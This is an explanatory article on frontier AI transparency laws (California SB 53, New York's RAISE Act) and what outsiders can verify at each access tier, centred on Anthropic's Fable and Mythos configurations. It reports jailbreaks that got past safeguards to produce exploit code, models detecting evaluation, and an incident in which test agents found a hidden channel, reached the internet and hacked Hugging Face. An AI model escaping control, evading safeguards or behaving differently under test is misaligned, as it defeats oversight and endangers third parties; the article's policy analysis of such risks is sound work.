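# Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers and what outsiders can verify at each level of model access

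## Frontier models, access tiers and outside checks

Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require these companies to publish documents about the safety of their models and report some matters to governments. The laws mostly govern what developers must state. How far outsiders can confirm those statements depends on their access to the model, which varies considerably because developers now often offer one model in several forms, to different groups and with different safeguards.

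### Frontier models and what their developers know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training by the developer. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to perform that many. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model, and some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

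*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by performance. It counts any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, because capability is closer than computing power to what makes a model risky. Computing power is more practical in one respect, since a developer can work it out before training starts. But outsiders usually cannot measure it, so they have to rely on the developer for the figure that decides whether the law covers a model.

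The developer holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. It also holds the training data, the training records, the results of its own tests (including any that went badly) and the logs of how people use the product. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the size, architecture, training data and training methods of two of Anthropic's most capable models as undisclosed when they were released in 2026.

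Outsiders mainly get the system card, a developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes tests that the company ran before release, some of them under its own policy on severe risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the card for those models at over 200 pages. But length is a poor guide to quality. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of good testing, when completeness shows only that they filled in the documentation.

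### Disclosure and verification

Company accounts raise the same problem. A company discloses in its accounts that it has, say, $10 million in the bank. An auditor from another firm then asks the bank for the balance. If the two figures match, the auditor has verified the claim using evidence that doesn't come from the company. Shareholders never see the bank's letter, but they rely on the independent auditor who did.

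Much of the relevant evidence about AI systems has to stay private. A full account of how a model's safeguards work, for example, would help people trying to break them. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone therefore cannot justify trust, and that experts with confidential access should do the checking and publish their conclusions. They also say that AI systems currently get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

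Verification here means checking whether a claim is true. Evaluation is broader, because an evaluator measures what a model does and may find something the developer never mentioned. The hardest thing to verify is that nothing is missing. An auditor could confirm every sentence in a system card and still not know whether the developer ran another test, disliked the result and left it out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They also borrow the term "expectations gap" from accounting, where it describes the public's tendency to think an audit guarantees more, such as the absence of fraud, than auditors have undertaken to establish.

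*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, has the fullest discussion of whether disclosure is worth much if nobody checks it. It concludes that disclosure is necessary but often insufficient, drawing on the history of two other industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they spent decades telling the public that the science was unsettled. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. In both cases the companies published plenty, but nobody independent could compare their public statements with the internal evidence.

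The comparison has limits, and Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency themselves. The argument depends only on a company with a product to sell knowing more about the product's risks than anyone else does. Disclosure is also useful before any audit, because employees, researchers and courts can hold the developer to the specific claims it has published.

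### Who wants to know what

Users want to know whether the product behaves as advertised. A business building on a model also wants to know whether the model answering its requests today is the one the system card describes.

To produce results that others can reproduce, academic researchers need a version of the model that stays the same and need to know which filters the developer has placed around it. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) looked at six developers and found that most were not open enough about either. Some researchers also risked losing their accounts, because the companies' terms of service did not clearly allow probing for dangerous behaviour.

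Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a model, often before its release. They typically assess what the model could do at its worst and whether its safeguards hold. Most depend on access granted by the developer, so Harrington and Vermeulen prefer to call their work "second party" and reserve "third party" for testers who have no arrangement with the developer. The broader use of "third party" remains common, but their concern is fair, because a company that grants access can also choose the testers and favour research that suits its own priorities.

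Regulators need to determine whether a developer has followed the law and its own published rules, and whether an incident calls for action. The public, including journalists, investors and insurers, mostly wants to know whether the risk is acceptable, and usually has to rely on what others find. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, so they recommend that policy should often favour publication over confidential reporting.

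These groups also know things that developers do not. A company's staff may share the same blind spots, and the thousands of people willing to test a public model far outnumber them.

### The ladder of access

An access tier defines who may use a model and with which safeguards. The tiers below are listed in rough order of openness.

| Access tier | Who can use the model | Who outside the company can test it |
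|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Nobody |
| Evaluators only | Testers the developer has chosen | Those testers, on agreed terms |
| Vetted partners | Organisations or people the developer has approved | The partners, within their contracts |
| General release | Any paying or registered user | Anyone, through the public product |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Anyone, including by inspecting and altering the weights |

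In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) proposed an earlier version with six steps, from fully closed to fully open. One of her examples was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 so that it and its partners could study possible harms between releases. She concluded that greater openness makes a system easier to audit but harder to control.

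This still generally holds, but access to current frontier models is less orderly than the ladder suggests. A small group of evaluators may get deeper access to an unreleased model than millions of users will ever get to the released one. The tiers also often differ in their safeguards, not just in who belongs to them. Developers sometimes give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions, as with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes as two configurations of one model. A configuration is an underlying model combined with a particular set of safeguards, settings and tools.

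*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that safeguards on the public version can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Limits on how fast a user can send requests can also keep a tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. General release greatly increases the number of people who can test a model, but their findings apply to the public configuration and may not carry over to the version that partners or staff are using.

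When a developer releases a model's weights for download, anyone can examine the model without the developer's permission. But the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw access, and other people can change the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Outsiders can learn little about copies altered in this way by testing the original model, however carefully, and nobody has a list of the copies. The download also usually doesn't include the training data or the developer's internal records.

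### Querying a model and inspecting it

Most outsiders can only send a model requests and read its answers. This is black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set it beside deeper forms:

- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- White-box access opens up the whole model. The tester can read the weights, watch the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer, and train the model further.
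- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation, and the findings of the developer's own tests.

Suppose a model declines to answer a question about a dangerous virus. From the refusal alone, a black-box tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or would have answered if a separate filter had not blocked the request. A developer can settle part of this by letting the tester query a version with the filter switched off. With white-box access, the tester can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has the capability despite refusing. The tester would need the developer's records to learn what the training data included about viruses.

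Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

There is still a good case for black-box testing as a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are easy to repeat, work whatever the system's internal design, and produce concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It also says that the results are bound to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That seems too strong now, because it assumes that the tester queries the same configuration that people actually use and that the model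 behaves the same way under test. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them.

Testers with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as secure reading rooms and temporary accounts. They add that evaluators also need information about the model and time to work. Evaluators often get days when they would want weeks.

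### From structured access to "trust but verify"

The idea of letting people use a model without giving them a copy took shape in the early 2020s. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the idea and gave the first full account of it. The developer runs the model on its own servers. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web interface or from their own software, under rules that OpenAI set. The developer can withdraw this kind of access if a capability turns out to be dangerous, whereas it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

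Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse, though he also wanted developers to find ways for researchers to study private models without being given copies. But the arrangement that keeps out malicious users also lets the developer decide who may investigate its product.

AI companies then made voluntary commitments, none of which gave outsiders a right to access. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts, and would make it easier for third parties to find and report flaws. The G7 countries secured similar commitments to publish reports. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish more about safety and to give further detail to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

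California then tried legislation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was published in June 2025. Its principle is "trust but verify", meaning that policy should draw on developers' expertise about their own technology and make sure that others can check what they say. The report recommends public disclosure, outside evaluation with legal protection for good-faith researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release.

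SB 53 followed in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), a Carnegie follow-up, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify it. One co-author, Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic. Verification is the less developed part. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

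As a model passes from staff to evaluators, then to partners and then to the public, the people who can test the developer's statements about it change, even if the statements stay the same. Who gains or loses the ability to check what at each step?

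## How one model is offered at several levels of access

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 pair, are also one model under two names. When Anthropic launched them on 9 June 2026, it made Fable available to everyone and gave Mythos only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable has extra safeguards on subjects such as hacking and biology, and Mythos has some of them lifted.

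### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a user of Anthropic's app asks Fable 5 for code that exploits a flaw in a web server.

1. Safeguard classifiers screen the conversation. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model.
2. A classifier flags the request as cybersecurity and stops Fable from answering.
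3. The request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and Opus answers instead. Anthropic calls this handover fallback.
4. The user sees a notice that Opus handled the request.

Anthropic's system card for the pair lists a further topic, work on building frontier AI models. The safeguard for this topic originally weakened Fable's answers without notifying users, as the blogger Willison (2026) recorded in *10th June 2026*, but Anthropic switched it to visible fallback within two days.

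When a business connects its own software to the model, its flagged requests fail by default, and the response includes a category of reason. The business can then send the request to another model itself or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. If Anthropic's servers switch models, the response records the switch. The business decides what its customers see, so someone using Fable through its product may not know which model answered.

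The classifiers also stop many harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that a person who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material. The company calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic says that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. The average covers all users, most of whom rarely ask about software exploits or viruses. A biologist would have triggered the safeguards much more often, because at launch Fable handed over most questions about biology and chemistry. Users can count the fallbacks in their own sessions, but only Anthropic has the data to calculate the overall figure.

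Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company wanted the records to reduce false alarms and to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. Customers have no obvious way to confirm either promise.

Some businesses objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic has since loosened it. Under a system described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, business customers will store the data in cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. This is better for privacy, but it also leaves much of the evidence of misuse with the customers.

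### Separate programmes for hacking and biology

Anthropic uses the name Mythos 5 for versions of Fable 5 with different safeguards lifted for different users. At launch, it described the version for its cybersecurity partners as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned a separate version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place.

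By November 2026, each field had its own application process, according to Anthropic's product page for the current version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Route to the model | Who can use it | Difference from ordinary Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | All users | None |
| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply and pass Anthropic's vetting | Looser cybersecurity safeguards |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists who apply and pass Anthropic's vetting | Looser biology safeguards, with the others still in place |
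| Claude Security | All customers on the Claude Enterprise plan | Mythos scans the customer's code and suggests fixes, but the customer cannot query it directly |

The two verification programmes also cover some of Anthropic's less capable models, so a security team might have looser safeguards on an Opus model without using Mythos. Claude Security is even harder to rank as a level of access. It lets thousands of people see work done by a restricted model, but they can judge only the flaws it reports in their own code.

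These differences affect which claims a user can check. A vaccine researcher in the life sciences programme may be able to confirm that Mythos is good at designing proteins, but still runs into the cyber filters when asking about hacking. A bank's security team may be able to test its hacking skills, but runs into the biology filters. When a "Mythos user" vouches for one of Anthropic's claims, readers may want to ask which programme the user belongs to.

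### From Mythos Preview to general release

Mythos began as a restricted product with no public counterpart. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), the company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

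Anthropic chose partners whose software would be disastrous to lose. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The two statements may be consistent, because the earlier one called for filters that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic admitted that Fable's filters were imprecise. But the change was quick, and it determined whether the public could use the model.

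Some outside evidence supported the decision. Participants in an external bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

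### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the directive contained no specific details and that officials had so far offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt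 nearly all new releases of frontier models.

Anthropic later published more of its case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers had got past a filter without reaching anything dangerous about Mythos. The argument is strong, but it depends on tests that Anthropic ran on its own product while trying to get it back on the market.

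The restricted tier came back first, when the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed this and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

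Anthropic made several changes and promises around the return:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. The cost was more false alarms during ordinary coding.
- It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models.
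- It promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government testing.
- It began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

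Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If they were right about the old ones, the government had suspended a model that already had very strong safeguards. Amazon and Anthropic seem to have broadly agreed on what the model did, but they had no shared standard for judging how much it mattered. The severity scale is meant to help with this problem.

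For almost three weeks, ordinary users and independent researchers could not test Fable 5. The effects on Mythos lasted longer. Glasswing had brought in partners from more than 15 countries before the directive, but in September the new Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others.

### A boundary that keeps moving

Since then Anthropic has repeatedly changed what Fable will answer, sometimes without changing the model. On 7 August it introduced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's testing. Fable could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then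 Claude Opus 5.

A researcher who tested Fable 5 on biology in June and again in late August would have found a noticeably different product, though its name and weights had not changed. Anyone trying to reproduce a result therefore needs to know the test date and safeguard version as well as the model name.

Version 5.1 followed on 1 September and changed the limits on cybersecurity use. Fable users could now search source code for vulnerabilities but still could not get help writing exploits. Fable also handed over requests for penetration testing, where a security team simulates an attack on its own systems. Anthropic said users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards per session.

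Version 5.2 came out on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it was again one underlying model with two names, and organisations could apply for Mythos through the verification programmes. Seven months earlier, Mythos had been available only to about 50 chosen partners. Anthropic still decides which applicants get access.

### How OpenAI's scheme compares

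OpenAI offers its models in a similar way. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders looser safeguards for approved defensive work and keeps stronger controls on general use, according to the security blog Security Point Break (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity version of its model, in a limited preview to people responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners could get unrestricted access to OpenAI's cyber-capable models.

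This scheme is closer to a graded series of access levels than Anthropic's is, at least within cybersecurity. General users get the least access, verified defenders get more, and defenders of critical infrastructure get their own version.

The next generation also had special versions. On its Mythos 5.2 page, Anthropic compares the model with GPT-6 Astra on most tests but with GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test, where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent. According to a note under the table, each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the scores do not show which model is better at hacking. Most readers could not test this themselves, because they cannot use either model.

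### Which configuration a system card describes

When one model is used in several configurations, a test result needs to identify which one was tested. In the cards for versions 5 and 5.1, Anthropic explains that it tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to measure what the public gets. It also commits to stating each time which one it used.

| Claim | Configuration that Anthropic tested |
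|---|---|
| How much version 5 could help with biological weapons | Mostly an earlier "helpful-only" version, without safeguards against harmful requests, and the final Mythos 5 for some tests |
| How good the model is at hacking | Mythos without cyber safeguards |
| How well the cyber safeguards resist attack | Fable |
| How safely the model works as an agent, using tools on its own | Mythos |
| Whether the model deceives users or ignores their limits | Mainly Mythos, with some additional tests of Fable or of fallback |
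| How well version 5.1 does on general benchmarks | Mainly Fable with its safeguards on |

Testing the least restricted version for dangerous abilities makes sense because a filter might fail, or a thief might get the model without one. Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier helpful-only version with the finished Mythos 5, but expected their risky capabilities to be broadly similar.

Agentic safety results are harder to carry over from one configuration to the other. In the summary of the version 5 card, Anthropic gives the results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5", which is a fair starting point because the weights are the same. Fable and Mythos should, for example, be about equally likely to follow hidden instructions in a web page meant to hijack the model. But a classifier can interrupt Fable in the middle of a long task and bring in Opus 4.8, and a test of Mythos alone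 does not include that handover. The agentic safety of Fable, the product most people use, is therefore still inferred from tests of Mythos. The handover may well make little difference, since Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use.

The summary of the 5.1 card likewise gives the agentic results for Mythos. The card's coverage of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deceiving users, includes a section on the effects of fallback.

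There is a similar gap for Mythos customers. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic describes the Mythos it tested as having "no safeguards", but says that vetted users get a version with only certain safeguards relaxed. A life scientist with Mythos access therefore uses something between the tested Mythos and the public Fable. Results for both are useful to her, but neither configuration is exactly the one she has.

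Even Fable's behavior depends on how people access it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model handled such requests better when tested with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. A business that builds its own product on Fable writes its own instructions, so it may not get the better result.

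Some of Fable 5.1's published benchmark scores partly reflect another model's work, because when its safeguards intervened during a test, Opus 4.8 usually completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 the biology tasks. On one computer-use benchmark, Anthropic instead scored any task where the safeguards intervened as zero. These interventions can noticeably affect results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The gap was much smaller on a scientific test of version 5.2, where Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent.

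Publishing both scores is good practice because readers can see roughly how much the safeguards lower performance. But the public can try to reproduce only the Fable score. For version 5.2, the cybersecurity and protein design results are for Mythos only.

The biology trials for version 5.2 also used Mythos. In one exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, according to a system card passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the next biological risk threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have crossed it. His review calls the model Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters, so someone quoting it could easily attribute a Mythos result to the public product.

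### Who should decide

Anthropic has tiers mainly because it often cannot tell a dangerous request from a useful one by reading it. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. When a dangerous request and a useful one look the same, it helps much more to know who is asking, and checking that requires some kind of vetting.

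Speed was another reason. Anthropic says waiting for precise biology filters would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. It also wanted to give defenders a head start. In early June, it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards.

These are good reasons for restricting some capabilities, but they do not show that the developer should choose who gets them. The safeguard against frontier AI development is the clearest example of the problem. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up rivals whose safeguards may be weaker, and admits it is uncertain how serious that risk is. The company also has a commercial interest in making its best model less useful to competitors, and its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models. Its safety concern may be entirely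 sincere, but outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

Private vetting also affects who can do research. The first Glasswing partners were organisations responsible for important software. That choice makes sense for fixing flaws quickly, but less sense for checking whether Anthropic's claims are true. In June the company said it would give priority to safety testers, among others, in later expansions. Biologists waited longer. In August Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it announced the first participants in its life sciences programme only in September.

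A government would not necessarily make the decision more fairly. The June directive excluded people by nationality, including some who worked at Anthropic, and came without a detailed explanation. Anthropic responded that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A researcher whom Anthropic denies access to Mythos could reasonably ask the company to meet the same standards.

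## What the law makes developers publish

Developers still decide who can use their restricted models, but the law now sets a minimum for what they must publish about those models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording, and the European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies. Each law requires developers to publish some information and send some to a government office in confidence, but the American and European laws divide it very differently.

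### California's framework and transparency report

Most duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk. In the text of the law, which AGORA reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

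- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition seems to exclude cyberattacks that a human supervises, such as one in which a criminal guides a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. Yet one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos is that it could help human hackers. The company reports on that risk, though SB 53 may not require it to.

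Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a frontier AI framework on their websites. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's abilities could be dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

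A developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, points out that this makes the framework's commitments legally binding. For example, a developer that promises in its framework to have outside experts test every new model for biological risks breaks the law if it skips the test for one model, even though SB 53 itself does not require outside testing. But the developer can drop the promise for future models if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

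The transparency report covers a particular model. A developer has to publish one by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must provide:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

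Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow the framework for that model. A system card that contains all this information counts as a transparency report.

The summaries can be short. A large developer could arguably comply by writing "We tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It stayed below our threshold. One outside group took part," and adding similar lines for the other risks. Anthropic's card for version 5.1 gives far more detail than that. Much of what outsiders learn from system cards is therefore voluntary, and unless a developer has promised the extra detail in its framework, it could stop publishing it without breaking SB 53.

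Developers do not have to publish a model's size, its training data or their full test results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosures among the requirements that lawmakers removed when they narrowed the vetoed SB 1047 into SB 53. The law also does not expressly require a developer to state which configuration it tested, so Anthropic is keeping its own commitment when it labels each result as Fable or Mythos.

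### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their framework. The wording is not limited to the required documents, so a blog post or interview could count too.

The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that the company's own test results contradict might meet the first condition but not the second.

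The ban also helps with the completeness problem, the difficulty of checking that a developer has left nothing out. If a developer ran three tests for biological risk and summarised only the two reassuring ones, its summary could be misleading even if every sentence was true. Someone would still have to find out about the third test. The ban covers only catastrophic risk, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's promise not to train models on stored Fable conversations, for example, though other laws may.

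Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

For example, a developer might note in its redacted framework that it removed details of its biology classifier because they would help people evade it. Readers would know roughly what was missing, but they could not judge whether the developer needed to remove it, and SB 53 does not require anyone else to approve the decision.

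The description rule also applies only to redactions. Large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, so they can often leave out sensitive details without redacting anything or having to explain the omission.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. For any company this large, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to publish the basic transparency report it requires.

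### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must also tell the office about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

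| Information | Which frontier developers provide it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework, with any redactions | Large ones | The public |
| Basic transparency report | All | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Large ones | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large ones | The state, in confidence |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All | The state, in confidence |
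| Information redacted from published documents | All that redact | The developer, which must keep it for five years |

The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by filing a request. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

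The legislature exempted these reports from disclosure because they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. That reason is sensible while a weakness remains open but less convincing once the developer has fixed it, and the exemption has no expiry date.

The definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out some serious events. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

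*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that shows how hard the definition could be to apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, and had turned off the usual safeguards. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

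If nobody was hurt, the loss of control alone would not make this a critical safety incident. The provision on deception might apply because the test was meant to measure hacking, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and their behaviour revealed enough risk. The developer initially decides whether to report.

### How New York and Illinois differ

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was tougher than the final one. It included a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

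The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such ban and much lower penalties. It defines a frontier model, a large developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in almost the same words as SB 53. Its rules on transparency reports, false statements and redactions are also the same as SB 53's.

New York requires more in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and a developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the state's agreement. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of concluding that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did.

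A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It can write further rules, and the Act specifically allows it to consider making developers submit their frameworks or publish more after an incident. Developers' duties could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature.

Large developers must also file with the office a statement that identifies their main owners and contacts, and they share the office's running costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which companies accept that the law covers them. Outsiders usually cannot work this out for themselves.

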